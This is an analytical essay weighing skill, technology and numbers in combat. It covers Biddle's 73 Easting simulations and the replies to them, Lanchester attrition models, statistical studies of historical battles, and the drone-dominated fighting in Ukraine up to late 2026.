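| On the surface | No | Yes | Yes | Concentrated | 2 (base case) |
| Dug in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Concentrated | Almost 50 |
| Dug in | No | Yes | Yes | Concentrated | 5 |
| On the surface | Yes | Yes | Yes | Concentrated | About 2 |
| On the surface | Yes | No | Yes | Concentrated | 39 |
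| On the surface | No | No | Yes | Concentrated | 16 |
| On the surface | No | No | No | Concentrated | 40 |
| On the surface | No | Yes | Yes | Strung out | More than 25 |

### Why fixing one mistake hardly helped

In the simulation, digging in alone raised American losses from 2 vehicles to 5, and a warning alone left them at about 2. When both Iraqi mistakes were corrected, the Americans lost almost 50 vehicles, rather than the 5 or so expected if the effects were separate. Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30, so the loss-exchange ratio went from 43 Iraqi vehicles for each American one to roughly 0.6.

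Biddle explains this by the conditions each piece of technology needs to work. Thermal sights are useful at long range only if a target is in view. A properly dug tank position is a ramp. At the deep end, the whole tank is below ground and only the commander looks out. When the commander sees a target, the driver moves up the ramp until the turret clears the edge and the gun can fire. In a sandstorm, the Iraqi commander sees nothing until the Americans are close, so the tank stays hidden from Americans who could otherwise have hit it from far away, and the fight starts at short range, where the Iraqis can see too.

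Air supremacy helped the ground troops by keeping Iraqi crews out of their vehicles, but only if nobody warned the crews. The Americans could therefore win with few losses either by destroying visible tanks from beyond the range at which the Iraqis could see or by catching the crews outside. To avoid this, the Iraqis had to prevent both.

The value of thermal sights therefore depends on what the Iraqis do. When the Iraqis make both mistakes, the Americans lose 2 vehicles with the sights and 16 without them. When the Iraqis have warning but stay on the surface, the sights reduce American losses by 37 vehicles. When the Iraqis make neither mistake, the Americans lose almost 50 vehicles even with the sights.

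Two rows of the table describe nearly the same situation. Without thermal sights, the Americans lose 39 vehicles when the Iraqis have had warning, and 40 when the Iraqis are surprised but air attacks have not driven out their crews. In both cases the two sides can see equally far and the Iraqi crews are at their guns. The agreement between the figures is reassuring, but it also means that the table has fewer independent tests than rows.

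American skill mattered too. In the last row, the Americans have all their technology and the Iraqis make both mistakes, but the American formation is strung out over 30 kilometres, as Biddle thinks a poorly trained unit might be after a long march. The vehicles arrive a platoon at a time. Each platoon destroys some Iraqis from a distance, but too few to stop the rest from shooting back, and American losses rise from 2 to more than 25. The comparison is between very good and poor use of the same equipment by an attacker, so it does not show how much an already excellent attacker could gain by improving.

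The defender's gain is clearer. With American equipment and tactics unchanged, the number of surviving Iraqi vehicles rose from about 5 to about 60, assuming the Iraqis started with the 91 that Christenson and Zirkle counted. Digging in and posting scouts take few resources, so an attacker that relies on catching the other side in the open can lose most of its advantage without any change in its own force.

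Biddle concluded that new weapons make a skilled army far more dangerous to an unskilled one but make much less difference when both armies are skilled. He therefore advised the Pentagon not to pay for new equipment by cutting training, and he doubted that the Gulf War had shown a "revolution in military affairs", the fashionable idea that precision weapons and better information were about to transform war.

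### The replies in *International Security*

The journal that published Biddle's article printed three replies to it in 1997. Biddle answered them briefly there and at length in the *Commentary* paper. The critics' arguments below are as he reports them.

Press cited two battles to argue that skill and technology were each sufficient. At the Burqan oil field, Marines with old equipment beat off an Iraqi counterattack without losses, so he concluded that skill alone would have been enough. In the Wadi al-Batin, American tanks won at close range, where Biddle's theory supposedly predicts heavy losses. Press thought the M1A1's armour made it almost invulnerable, so technology alone would have been enough as well.

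Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is much easier than attacking prepared positions, and that their own short attack hit Iraqis who were on the move or forming up. Defenders had often beaten off clumsy attacks with few losses before 1991. He added that his theory predicts heavy losses against skilled defenders, whatever the range, and that the Iraqis at the Wadi al-Batin were not skilled. At least 76 T-72s fired at point-blank range from stationary positions but scored only between four and eleven hits on American tanks. They still destroyed four M1A1s by hitting the thinner armour on the sides and rear. In the Second World War, 70 per cent of German hits on American Sherman tanks struck the sides or rear, so a competent defender could expect more such shots. The Army had also sent about as many Bradleys as M1s into close combat, and nobody thought Bradleys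 were invulnerable.

I think Biddle wins the argument about armour but is less convincing on whether skill would have been enough. His best evidence that it wouldn't is the run without thermal sights or air supremacy, in which the Americans lost 40 vehicles. But every crew in Janus has American-quality skills unless an analyst enters a mistake. The simulated Iraqis in this run sat on the surface and had no warning, but they aimed, loaded and coordinated their fire as Americans would. They lost 2.3 vehicles for every American vehicle they destroyed. On Biddle's figures, the Arab armies of 1967 lost 7.5 tanks for every Israeli tank they destroyed. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that the run makes the Iraqis about three times too good to test what a large gap in skill can do without new technology.

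The same assumption strengthens another of Biddle's claims. If Iraqis who shoot like Americans still lose 86 vehicles to the Americans' 2 because of two mistakes, then the real Iraqis, who also shot badly, had no chance. So the runs give much stronger support to his claim that such mistakes were enough to ruin the Iraqis than to his claim that the Coalition needed new technology to win with so few losses.

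Biddle's stronger argument for the second claim is historical. In March 1918 the German assault troops were more skilled than the British and at least as well equipped, yet their loss rate was at least a hundred times the Coalition's. Press held that only the difference between the two sides' weapons mattered. Biddle thinks it also matters how advanced the weapons are in absolute terms, and suspects the Iraqis would have done about as badly in 1991 with American equipment. Nobody has tested that guess, though Christenson and Zirkle ran a version of the simulation in which both sides had thermal sights.

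Thomas Keaney, a co-author of the Air Force survey's summary report, gave most of the credit to air power. He argued that bombing had left Iraqi troops throughout the theatre unable or unwilling to respond, and that 73 Easting was unusual because the Iraqis there had massed for a defence. Biddle answered that the brigade at 73 Easting held only about 15 of the blocking force's 80 kilometres, and that the results elsewhere along that front were much the same. Bombing hadn't stopped Iraq from moving that force after the ground war began. The Iraqis had been nearly as inept in the 1980s, when the Iranian air force hardly threatened them.

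Biddle and Keaney disagree less than they seem to. Biddle agrees that aircraft were essential, and his account of the empty tanks is one of the better explanations of their effect. The main disagreement is over whether bombing created Iraqi incompetence or exploited it, and Iraq's record in its earlier war with Iran supports Biddle. Control of the air wasn't enough against every target, as the Coalition's long and mostly fruitless hunt for Scud missile launchers showed.

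Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts proposed a different cause, "situation awareness", or how well each side knew what was going on around it. They tied it to friction, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word for the accidents and confusion that make simple things difficult in war. Watts's later book *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* uses the Gulf War to argue at length that friction persists whatever the technology. Mahnken and Watts also accused Biddle of resting a theory of war on a simulation of one small battle.

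Biddle pointed out that the simulations took up eight of his article's forty pages. He found the new theory too vague to test, since it gave no way to tell how much awareness a side had. In both battles that Mahnken and Watts used to illustrate it, Burqan and Khafji, the Iraqis surprised the Coalition at the start, but the Coalition won. But Biddle accepted that knowing what is happening on the battlefield matters, and treated it as a product of skill and equipment.

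At 73 Easting, the Americans knew more than the Iraqis partly because they had thermal sights, and no skill would have let an Iraqi gunner see through the sandstorm without them. But the Iraqis also knew less than their own equipment allowed. They had scouts and radios, and a commander who treated silence from his scouts as a warning would have learned in time that an attack was coming, without any new equipment. Digging in would also have made the lack of thermal sights matter much less.

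### How far to trust the re-runs

The Janus base case roughly matched the real losses, but this is only limited evidence that the model works. Christenson and Zirkle had expected to leave some Iraqi vehicles empty to match history, but the Americans won as easily as in the real battle even with every Iraqi vehicle manned from the start. We therefore can't tell from the match whether the empty tanks mattered. The losses may also have matched because errors cancelled out. The simulated American tanks fired 477 rounds, against 125 in reality, partly because the analysts had no data on the depleted-uranium ammunition that the real tanks used.

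Daniels and Petty (2012) later matched the same history in another way. In *Recreating the Battle of 73 Easting in a Constructive Combat Model*, they used a commercial simulation in which the Iraqis kept killing far too many Americans. They got the historical result only after they cut the hit probabilities of the T-72's gun to 10 per cent of their original values and those of the gun on Iraq's BMP-1 infantry vehicles to 25 per cent. Their only justification for those numbers was that they produced the historical result. Developers of the software attributed the gap to the Iraqis' poor training, motivation and leadership.

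Both models reproduce the battle, but the Iraqis lose in Janus because they can't see and in the other model because they can't shoot. The difference is probably due in part to Daniels and Petty giving both sides' sights the same limit of 1,000 metres, which removed the long-range advantage that decided the Janus runs. Matching the result of a single battle doesn't show which cause was at work, and Daniels and Petty add that the real outcome might have been unusual luck. Similar results at Medina Ridge and elsewhere make luck an unlikely explanation.

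The most striking number in Biddle's table, almost 50 American vehicles lost, also depends on the ramp. Army analysts ran their own version with the Iraqi tanks' hulls below ground but their turrets showing, and American losses were much closer to those in Biddle's runs with one mistake corrected. Biddle's explanation, which fits his theory well, is that a thermal sight can still target a visible turret. So anyone who doubts that Iraqi crews could have used ramps properly in the middle of a battle also has reason to doubt the figure of almost 50.

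Another weakness of that run is that the simulated Americans follow the paths the real ones drove, even as their losses mount. Biddle defends this by citing McMaster, who told him that his plan would have been the same with or without the changes. But that was a plan made before contact. After losing half a troop, real commanders would probably have stopped, backed off and called for artillery, and their losses would have been lower than 50, though perhaps still far above 2.

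Finally, the averages may rest on few runs. Christenson and Zirkle could do only three runs for each of their cases. If Biddle's cases had a similar number of runs, chance could explain the difference between 2 and 5 vehicles, but not the difference between 2 and almost 50.

The exercise is still useful, because a simulation works out what follows from its assumptions, and here the result wasn't obvious beforehand. Someone who believed that both mistakes mattered would probably not have guessed that fixing either one alone would barely help the Iraqis. Evidence from the battle also supports the mechanism, since American crews saw rounds pass through the sand piles and Iraqi crews ran back to their tanks under fire. The claim that defenders need to avoid nearly every serious mistake against an attacker with better sights and control of the air is therefore fairly well supported, at least for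 open desert, but the exact sizes of the effects are not.

Better evidence would require measurements of how real units trained and how they fought. For *Unit Training in the Gulf War* (1995), Horowitz, Orlansky and colleagues interviewed many veterans and became convinced that American units had trained hard and well. But the Army hadn't kept its assessments of how units performed in training, and there was little data beyond anecdotes on how individual units performed in combat. The researchers therefore could not relate units' training to their combat performance.

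## What attrition formulas and battle records show

When records of individual units are too thin, researchers can work out mathematically how quality and numbers should trade off, or look for patterns across hundreds of battles.

### Lanchester's two laws

The mathematics usually starts with Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who published his attrition equations in 1916. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the main result in a few lines. Let *B* be the number of Blue units still fighting and *R* the number of Red ones. Each Blue unit destroys *b* Red units an hour, each Red unit destroys *r* Blue units an hour, and everyone can see and shoot at everyone else. Then

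d*B*/d*t* = −*rR*

d*R*/d*t* = −*bB*

Blue's losses depend on how many Reds are shooting, whatever the number of Blues there are to shoot at. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves *bB* d*B* = *rR* d*R*. Integrating both sides gives

*bB*² − *rR*² = constant

The left side stays constant throughout the battle, so if it starts positive, Red must reach zero first and Blue wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness per unit times the square of its numbers, which is why people call this the square law.

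Suppose 100 Blue units face 300 Red ones. The sides are evenly matched when *b* × 100² = *r* × 300², so each Blue unit has to be nine times as effective as a Red one. If the units were equally good, Blue might lose 3 of its 100 in the first hour while Red lost 1 of its 300. Blue would take three times the losses with a third of the units, so it would shrink nine times as fast in proportion to its size. With units three times as effective as Red's, Blue still loses all 100, and Red finishes with about 245. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) works out the case where Blue's units are exactly nine times as effective, in which both sides dwindle together towards nothing and neither wins.

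The trade is much kinder to the smaller side if nobody can see what they are shooting at. Gunners who shell a wood hit more people when more people are hiding in it, so each side's losses depend on both numbers:

d*B*/d*t* = −*rRB*

d*R*/d*t* = −*bBR*

Dividing one equation by the other now gives d*B*/d*R* = *r*/*b*, so *bB* − *rR* stays constant. This is the linear law, under which 100 Blue units match 300 Red ones if each Blue unit is three times as effective. Extra soldiers still add firepower, but they also give the enemy more targets, so they no longer dilute its fire. Lanchester thought hand-to-hand fighting in ancient battles also followed a linear law.

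According to *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021), a large but clumsy army can make up for poor skill with a modest increase in numbers under the square law, but not under the linear law. An army half as effective as its enemy needs 41 per cent more troops to match it under the square law and twice as many under the linear law, so skill makes up for smaller numbers better under the linear law.

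### What tactics can change in the equations

The effectiveness terms *b* and *r* combine weapons, training, terrain and everything else, so the formulas can't separate skill from technology. But MacKay shows two ways that tactics alone can change the result.

One is to fight the enemy a piece at a time. If Blue can catch the 300 Reds in three separate groups of 100, its units need to be only three times as effective as Red's, instead of nine times. Blue finishes the first fight with about 82 units and the second with about 58, and the third is a draw. In general, an enemy that fights in *N* equal pieces has its strength divided by *N*. In Biddle's simulations of 73 Easting, the strung-out American formation arrived a platoon at a time and was weakened in roughly this way.

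The other is to hide. An enemy that can't see a force has to fire without aiming, and if the force then spreads over twice the area, that fire does half the damage. MacKay's example is a tank force firing from well-dispersed, disguised positions at the edge of a wood. The tanks can still aim at the enemy, while the enemy has to shoot at the wood. But if the enemy finds the tanks, it can destroy them one group at a time because they are spread out.

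These two methods are the closest the formulas come to representing better judgment with the same equipment. Going from nine to three is a bigger gain than most new weapons provide. But both methods depend on information. To beat three groups in turn, a commander has to know where they are and reach each one before it can join the others, which may take more scouts or faster vehicles than the commander has.

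Analysts can also overstate the value of quality by misapplying the square law. Some military courses have taught students to weight each weapon by its power, add up the weights and then square the total. If a tank counts as 30 soldiers, 1,000 soldiers with 20 tanks count as 1,600 soldiers. MacKay shows that the square law squares only the number of units, then multiplies the result by their average effectiveness. In this example the wrong method overstates the force's strength by 57 per cent, because it squares the tanks' quality as well as their number.

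### How badly the formulas fit

Analysts have tested the two laws on the battles of Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk, and the fit was poor, especially at Kursk. MacKay expects this, because the square law assumes constant killing with everyone in range of everyone else, and nobody collects accurate daily figures in those conditions. Where good figures exist, they tend to describe a series of smaller engagements. Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, also call the fits unsatisfactory. They blame chance, since weather, equipment failures and mistakes can all affect a battle and the original equations leave them out.

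The military analyst Jerome Bracken suggested a looser formula in which numbers count to some power α that analysts estimate from the data. The square law is α = 2 and the linear law is α = 1. Researchers have since found that the best-fitting value varies widely with the battle and with what they count as a unit. MacKay reports that Dean Hartley's analysis of a range of battles implies α = 0.7. The table shows how much more effective each unit of the smaller side would have to be to offset the difference in numbers.

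| Outnumbered by | Square law (α = 2) | Linear law (α = 1) | Hartley's estimate (α = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 4 times | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 3 to 1 | 9 times | 3 times | 2.2 times |
| 5 to 1 | 25 times | 5 times | 3.1 times |

If α is below 1, additional troops do even less good than under the linear law. Another historical pattern also suggests that they help less than the square law predicts. According to *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel*, an attacker's casualties have tended to grow with the ratio of attackers to defenders, raised to the power 0.685. An attacker with three times the defender's numbers would have about twice the casualties of one with equal numbers. Under the square law, the attacker's casualties would fall as its advantage grew. An attacker who destroys an equal force of equal quality loses everyone, but one with a three-to-one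 advantage loses only 17 soldiers for every 100 defenders.

Neither estimate is reliable for forecasting. If a formula's exponent changes from battle to battle, fitting it to past battles doesn't let us predict the next one. And attackers with more troops may lose more because generals send the largest forces against the strongest positions.

### The three-to-one rule

The rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength implicitly assumes how effective each defender is relative to an attacker. If three to one is the break-even point, each defender must be nine times as effective as an attacker under the square law, or three times as effective under the linear law. There is no obvious reason for this advantage to be the same at a fortified line as at a roadblock that soldiers put up an hour ago. Liang and Zhong add random variation to the square law and compute the attacker's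 chance of winning. They find that the rule holds only for some combinations of the two sides' effectiveness and the losses each will accept before giving up.

It fits actual battles less well. The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019) uses a database made up almost entirely of field battles, most of which ended within a day. In 13 of them the attacker had only about a quarter to a half as many troops as the defender, and attackers won seven of those.

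Modern battles give a similar result. The Dupuy Institute also has 70 cases of American troops attacking Germans in Italy in 1943–44. The Americans won 42 per cent of the 26 attacks in which they had between 1.22 and 1.49 times the German numbers, and 43 per cent of the 30 in which they had between 1.5 and 1.95 times. So in most of the 70 attacks the Americans were well short of three to one, and the extra troops in the second group made no visible difference to how often they won.

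Win rates in Italy understate the benefit of having more soldiers, because generals choose when to attack. A general who trusts his troops or has found a weak spot will attack at poor odds, while one who faces a fortified ridge will wait until he has more soldiers. The recorded battles therefore pair small advantages in numbers with other advantages that the database doesn't show. Nobody can tell from win rates alone how much of the benefit this hides.

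The Dupuy Institute reports that force ratios also predicted success poorly in two older collections of battles. In one, compiled by an analyst named Willard, the battles clustered at ratios below two and above four. In the other, of Second World War engagements, most ratios fell between 1.5 and 4. The collections differ enough that they are unlikely to share an accidental flaw, but in both, commanders chose when to fight.

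### Dupuy's multiplier for skill

Trevor Dupuy thought analysts could predict battles if they counted the right things. He founded the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, or HERO, which collected battle data for the US Army and was a forerunner of the Dupuy Institute.

Dupuy's models score every weapon for its lethality, add up each side's scores, and adjust the totals for circumstances such as terrain, weather and whether the defenders had time to prepare. This gives a predicted ratio of combat power, which Dupuy compared with what had happened in battle. If one army kept doing better than predicted, he gave it a higher "combat effectiveness value", a multiplier covering training, leadership, morale and whatever else made its soldiers more productive. He put the German army's advantage over the British and Americans in the Second World War at about 20 per cent, so that 100 Germans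 were worth about 120 of their opponents.

That figure is modest for an army many historians regard as the most skilled of the war, and much too small to offset a three-to-one disadvantage under any of the formulas above. But it compares two competent armies. The gap between the Israelis and their Arab opponents, for example, was far wider.

Dupuy calculated the multiplier by treating skill as whatever was left over once he had accounted for weapons and circumstances, so any mistake in scoring a tank or a hill ends up in the figure for skill. A researcher can check this by estimating the multiplier from some battles and using it to predict others. A review of his method hosted by the Dupuy Institute warns that anyone who borrows one of his relationships should also use his way of scoring weapons, adding up forces and adjusting for circumstances, because the parts only reproduce historical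 results together. An analyst therefore can't take the 20 per cent and put it into Lanchester's equations.

### Biddle and Long's 223 battles

Biddle and Long used HERO's data to test several explanations at once. They started with 419 entries for battles since 1900. A 1997 review by the Institute for Defense Analyses had found that 48 of these counted the same fighting twice, and removing the duplicates left 381 battles. Many entries lacked necessary information, so Biddle and Long could use only 223.

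In 1984 Army historians checked 159 entries in the data for eight randomly chosen battles and judged 67 per cent wrong and another 18 per cent questionable. The Army corrected known errors in 1986 and 1987. When Biddle and Long checked 33 entries against official histories, 6 were still off by at least 20 per cent. They used the data anyway because they knew of no better source on individual battles.

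They measured success by the loss-exchange ratio, here the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's, so a low figure is good for the attacker. They then used regression, which estimates how much the outcome changes with each factor when the others stay the same. The first regression included the attacker's share of all troops present, the numbers of tanks, aircraft and artillery pieces per soldier, and how democratic each state was. It accounted for only 4 per cent of the variation in the ratio.

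The estimated effect of numbers was 0.357, with a standard error of 0.294. A standard error measures how far an estimate might be off by chance. Researchers usually want an effect to be at least twice its standard error before they believe in it, but this one was about 1.2 times. The estimate also implied that attackers with more troops lost slightly more for each defender they hit, the opposite of what we would expect if numbers reduced losses.

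The square law fits very poorly here. It predicts that if an attacker goes from equal numbers to three to one, with equally good troops on both sides, the attacker's losses per defender lost will fall by at least two-thirds. The estimate implies a small rise, and the predicted fall is far outside the margin of error. The linear law fits much better because it predicts no change.

When Biddle and Long added education, recent coups (as a sign of bad relations between soldiers and politicians) and culture, the share of variation explained rose from 4 to 42 per cent. Attackers from better-educated countries did better, and those with more recent coups than their opponents did worse. Democracy, which looked like an advantage in the first version, now looked like a handicap. Of the equipment variables, only artillery had a clear effect, and it favoured defenders, as offence-defence theory predicts.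 In the article's text, Biddle and Long call this the opposite of the prediction, but that doesn't match their own definition of the ratio.

Without the culture variables, the share explained fell back to 8 per cent, so nearly all of the improvement depended on them. They are much narrower than the word "culture" suggests. Biddle and Long used each country's main religion and gave each pairing of attacker and defender religions its own variable. The two strongest were Protestant or Catholic attackers against Buddhist, Confucian or Shinto defenders, and Jewish attackers against Muslim defenders. The first covers the United States fighting Japan and North Korea between 1943 and 1951. The second covers Israel fighting its Arab neighbours and a Palestinian force between 1948 and 1982.

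The main finding is that the Americans and Israelis did much better in those wars than troop numbers, types of weapon, education and coups would predict. Better tactics are a plausible reason, but better equipment could also be responsible, because the data count tanks without distinguishing between models. Biddle and Long say that something about these countries in these wars made a great difference, but that they can't be sure it was culture.

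They also argue that random errors in the data can hide real effects but not create false ones. This is correct for errors in the casualty figures, but random errors in the troop counts pull the estimated effect of numbers towards zero. Given how many errors the Army's reviewers found, the finding that numbers had no effect is the least secure of the results.

### A direct test of the modern system

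In *What Determines Military Victory?* (2012), Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz judged directly, rather than through proxies, whether armies in the decisive battles of modern wars had used Biddle's modern system. Armies that used it won more often, but use of the system predicted outcomes no better than older explanations based on features of the state, such as its form of government or civil-military relations.

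Supporters of Biddle can reply that education and civil-military relations matter because they help armies adopt good tactics, as Biddle and Long assume, so both should predict victory. But tactics are closer to the result than education is, and a good measure of them should predict victory better. Either the measure is rough or much of what makes some states better at fighting lies outside those tactics.

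The choice of battles is another weakness. Kathryn Cochran and Biddle's earlier co-author Stephen Long object that scholars can identify "decisive" battles only once they know how the war ended. Much of the fighting in a war is indecisive, and an army's skill should show there too. Anyone who reads about a famous victory is also likely to find good tactics in it.

### Studies that give more weight to numbers or wealth

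Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, analysed battles from 1600 to 1973, many of them from the same source that Biddle and Long later used. They concluded that numerical superiority remained crucial throughout, while leadership, morale and surprise also mattered. Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, argued that a country's form of government hardly affects its chances of winning, and he too found a greater role for material superiority.

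Biddle and Long attribute the disagreement to differences in method. They measured losses, while the other two studies used victory or defeat as the outcome. Both of those studies also included more than 200 battles from before the twentieth century and used HERO's subjective ratings of morale and surprise. Someone who rates an army's morale after reading about its victory may rate it too highly.

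The evidence that material strength matters is stronger for whole wars. Henderson and Bayer (2013), in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, compared military capabilities, wealth and democracy as predictors of victory in wars between states. All three made victory more likely, but capabilities had the largest effect, followed by wealth and then democracy. States with greater capabilities also fought shorter wars.

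Control of the air seems to matter as well. In *Air superiority and battlefield victory* (2020), a study of the decisive battles of conventional wars from 1932 to 2003, the side with air superiority was significantly more likely to win both the battle and the war. This result is hard to credit to technology alone, since an air force can win control of the air with better pilots, better aircraft or greater numbers.

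Michael Beckley (2010) used the same battles as Biddle and Long and added one variable, income per head. The richer side consistently had a better loss-exchange ratio. Once he controlled for income, education no longer had a clear effect, and neither did the American and Israeli pairings that had accounted for much of the earlier results. The income effect held when he removed the most unequal contests, when he kept only one battle a month between the same opponents, and when he measured development by energy use or steel output instead. Coups still affected the ratio, and democracy still appeared to worsen it.

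Beckley's finding weakens the claim that culture explains who fights well, but it leaves open whether skill or equipment is responsible. He argues that rich countries build more reliable weapons and can also afford to let soldiers fire ammunition and wear out engines in practice. He notes that Soviet crews used some of their equipment only in special exercises once or twice a year because it wore out so fast. Income per head is therefore a good predictor of who will fight well, but it gives a government little help in deciding whether to spend more on tanks or on training.

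### Losing fewer soldiers and winning

Beckley also points out that losses are a poor test of whether numbers matter. The loss-exchange ratio measures how well an army does soldier for soldier, so there is little reason to expect the larger army to have a better one. Large, poor countries have often relied on numbers because their soldiers were badly equipped. He quotes an old Finnish saying that each Finnish soldier is worth ten Russians, but what happens when the eleventh Russian shows up?

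Lanchester's linear law illustrates the same point. If 300 soldiers fight 100 equally good ones under that law, the two sides lose soldiers one for one, just as they would if their numbers were equal. A regression on loss ratios would show that numbers have no effect. But after each side has lost 100 soldiers, one army has 200 left and the other has none. Biddle and Long's result is therefore compatible with numbers deciding many or even most battles.

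Cochran and Long provide the best check on this, because they ran the same analysis on the same cases for two different outcomes. They built a new collection of loss ratios for wars between 1816 and 1990 from reference works and more than 70 university press books. It has 615 more battles than the cleaned HERO data. They combined it with figures for two-sided wars and applied a standard statistical model of victory developed by the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam.

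In 161 cases, each one state in one war, a state's share of military and economic resources strongly predicted winning, with an estimate seven times its standard error. Resources also improved the loss ratio, but that estimate was only a little more than twice its standard error. It was less than twice its standard error in a second version, which allowed for states in the same war not being independent cases. Troop quality had a clear effect on the loss ratio but no clear effect on who won.

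This explains much of the disagreement among scholars, who find that size matters when they look at victory and that quality matters when they look at losses, even in the same wars. But Reiter and Stam measured quality by military spending per soldier, which mixes training with equipment and much else, so the result is stronger evidence about quantity than about skill.

Wars also differ from battles because a government can fight on after a defeat or give up while it is winning. One standard data set lists India as the loser of its 1965 war with Pakistan, though India suffered only 0.86 casualties for each one it inflicted. China took its objective in one campaign of its 1979 war with Vietnam, but its losses persuaded it not to go on to Hanoi. Resources help a state keep fighting, which is probably part of the reason they predict who wins a war better than who wins a single battle.

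### Doubtful measures and familiar armies

Most of these studies have to use proxies for skill, and some are poor. *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* criticises the use of recent coups to measure relations between soldiers and politicians. A country may have no coups because its army accepts civilian control, or because its dictator has crippled the army too badly for it to attempt one. The United States and Saddam Hussein's Iraq can therefore get the same score, even though one would expect the purges and divided commands that kept Saddam safe to ruin an army's tactics.

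The battles are also a narrow sample. HERO's collection covers only 18 of the 46 twentieth-century wars between states on a standard list, and about 85 per cent of its battles involve the United States, Israel or Germany. It has one battle from the Vietnam War, with incomplete data, and no list of sources for checking its figures.

Those three countries had some of the best-trained armies of the century, and two of them usually had plenty of equipment. With so few countries involved, classifying one state differently can change a conclusion. Henderson and Bayer found that whether democracies in general are more likely to win depends on whether one counts Israel as Western. The collection also has little evidence on wars between two poor armies, including how much a gap in skill matters in them, and it stops in the 1980s, before cheap drones and precision weapons were common.

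## Drones, numbers and skill in Ukraine since 2022

The war that Russia began by invading Ukraine in February 2022 involves cheap drones and precision weapons, which the battle collections lack. Small camera drones now watch both sides of the front almost constantly, and other drones carry explosives to the targets the cameras find. The modern system protects soldiers largely by keeping them out of sight, so Biddle's theory faces a serious problem if nobody near the front can hide any more.

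Data on this war are poorer than data on the battles of 1944. *The Ukraine war is revolutionizing military technology. Whoever masters it wins*, a column answering Biddle, points out that both governments have reasons to keep casualties and ammunition use secret. Most published figures are estimates, and several come from Ukraine's armed forces, which have a stake in what the figures show.

### Fast advances and slow ones

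The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has measured the speed of offensives in this war and some earlier ones. The table combines figures from its *Seizing the Initiative in Ukraine*, a brief on Russian setbacks (CSIS 2025), and *Russian Blood and Treasure*, which covers the war up to June 2026.

| Offensive | Period | Average advance per day |
|---|---|---|
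| French and British, the Somme | 1916 | 80 m |
| Opening advances in Ukraine | 2022 | 3,000 to over 7,000 m |
| Ukrainian, southern front | Peak of summer 2023 | 90 m |
| Russian, towards Pokrovsk | February 2024 to January 2026 | 70 m |
| Russian, towards Kostiantynivka | August 2025 to June 2026 | 50 m |
| Russian, towards Sloviansk | December 2025 to June 2026 | 90 m |
| Ukrainian, near Oleksandrivka | January to June 2026 | 90 m |

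In *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver* (2022), Biddle calls Russia's invasion force undersized, but Ukraine had not yet mobilised enough reservists to fill the gaps in its line. Its northern defences had too few soldiers, and its southern ones were shallow and unprepared. Russian forces drove down the roads in long, unsupported columns and took about 115,000 square kilometres in less than five weeks. They also made no real attempt to win control of the air, an omission few people had expected, as Kofman notes in *The Russia-Ukraine War*.

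The columns outran their supplies, lost heavily and held their gains in the north for only a few weeks. By April Ukraine had won back more than 35,000 square kilometres by CSIS's count and more than 50,000 by Biddle's. Russia took the ground because the defence was thin and lost it largely because of how its troops had advanced, which fits Biddle's theory well. But the defence was thin partly because Ukraine had too few soldiers.

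The autumn of 2022 allows a closer comparison, because the same two armies fought two battles at about the same time. Russia put its better units into deep, prepared positions in Kherson, in the south, and held Kharkiv, in the north-east, with a thin line of weaker ones. In Kherson the Ukrainians made little progress for more than a month and had heavy casualties. In Kharkiv they retook more than 6,000 square kilometres in less than two weeks. The depth and quality of the defence can explain why one attack stalled and the other broke through, but the arrival of drones and guided missiles can't, because both sides had them. As with Operation Michael in 1918, though, the effect of skill depended partly on numbers, because Russia did not have enough good units to hold both places strongly.

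The Russians corrected this in about eight months. By late spring 2023 they had dug trenches, placed concrete anti-tank obstacles and widened some minefields from 120 metres to 500. When Ukraine attacked that summer, against an enemy with more soldiers, it gained 90 metres a day at its peak. War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, described small groups of infantry advancing from one tree line to the next while the front moved by hundreds of metres. Biddle, in *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum*, blames the slow advance on the new Russian defence, a type that attackers have struggled against for over a century. Neither side published reliable casualty figures for the offensive.

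By 2025 drones dominated the front. Russia attacked in small squads, and later often with pairs or single soldiers. Ukraine, which was short of infantry, relied on drones, mines and artillery and rarely sent soldiers on foot into the most dangerous areas. For much of the war Russia had suffered two or three casualties for each Ukrainian one. CSIS estimates that the ratio rose to nearly eight to one in the first half of 2026, with 30,000 to 34,000 Russian casualties a month, which implies around 4,000 Ukrainian ones. Russia was recruiting about 27,000 soldiers a month, so it was no longer replacing its losses despite its larger population.

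Russian casualties have since risen further. Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026), written with the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that maps the front, cites a Ukrainian count of 54,400 Russians killed or seriously wounded in October. Russia took 140 square kilometres that month and lost 167. For November, Saillofest (2026), in *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an*, reports more than 68,000 Russians killed or wounded, over twice the figure for November 2025, and a net Russian gain of less than 20 square kilometres. Kostenko (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, instead reports a net Russian loss that month, with Ukraine retaking 88 square kilometres. By either account, the front barely moved.

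### Biddle's case for continuity

Biddle argues that new weapons in Ukraine have produced fairly ordinary results. In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, August 2023), he compared tank losses there with those of the world wars. In a year and a half, Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half the tanks they started with. Germany lost 113 per cent of its initial tank force in 1943, which was possible because its factories kept building more. Britain lost 98 per cent of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918. Few people at the time concluded from such losses that the tank was finished.

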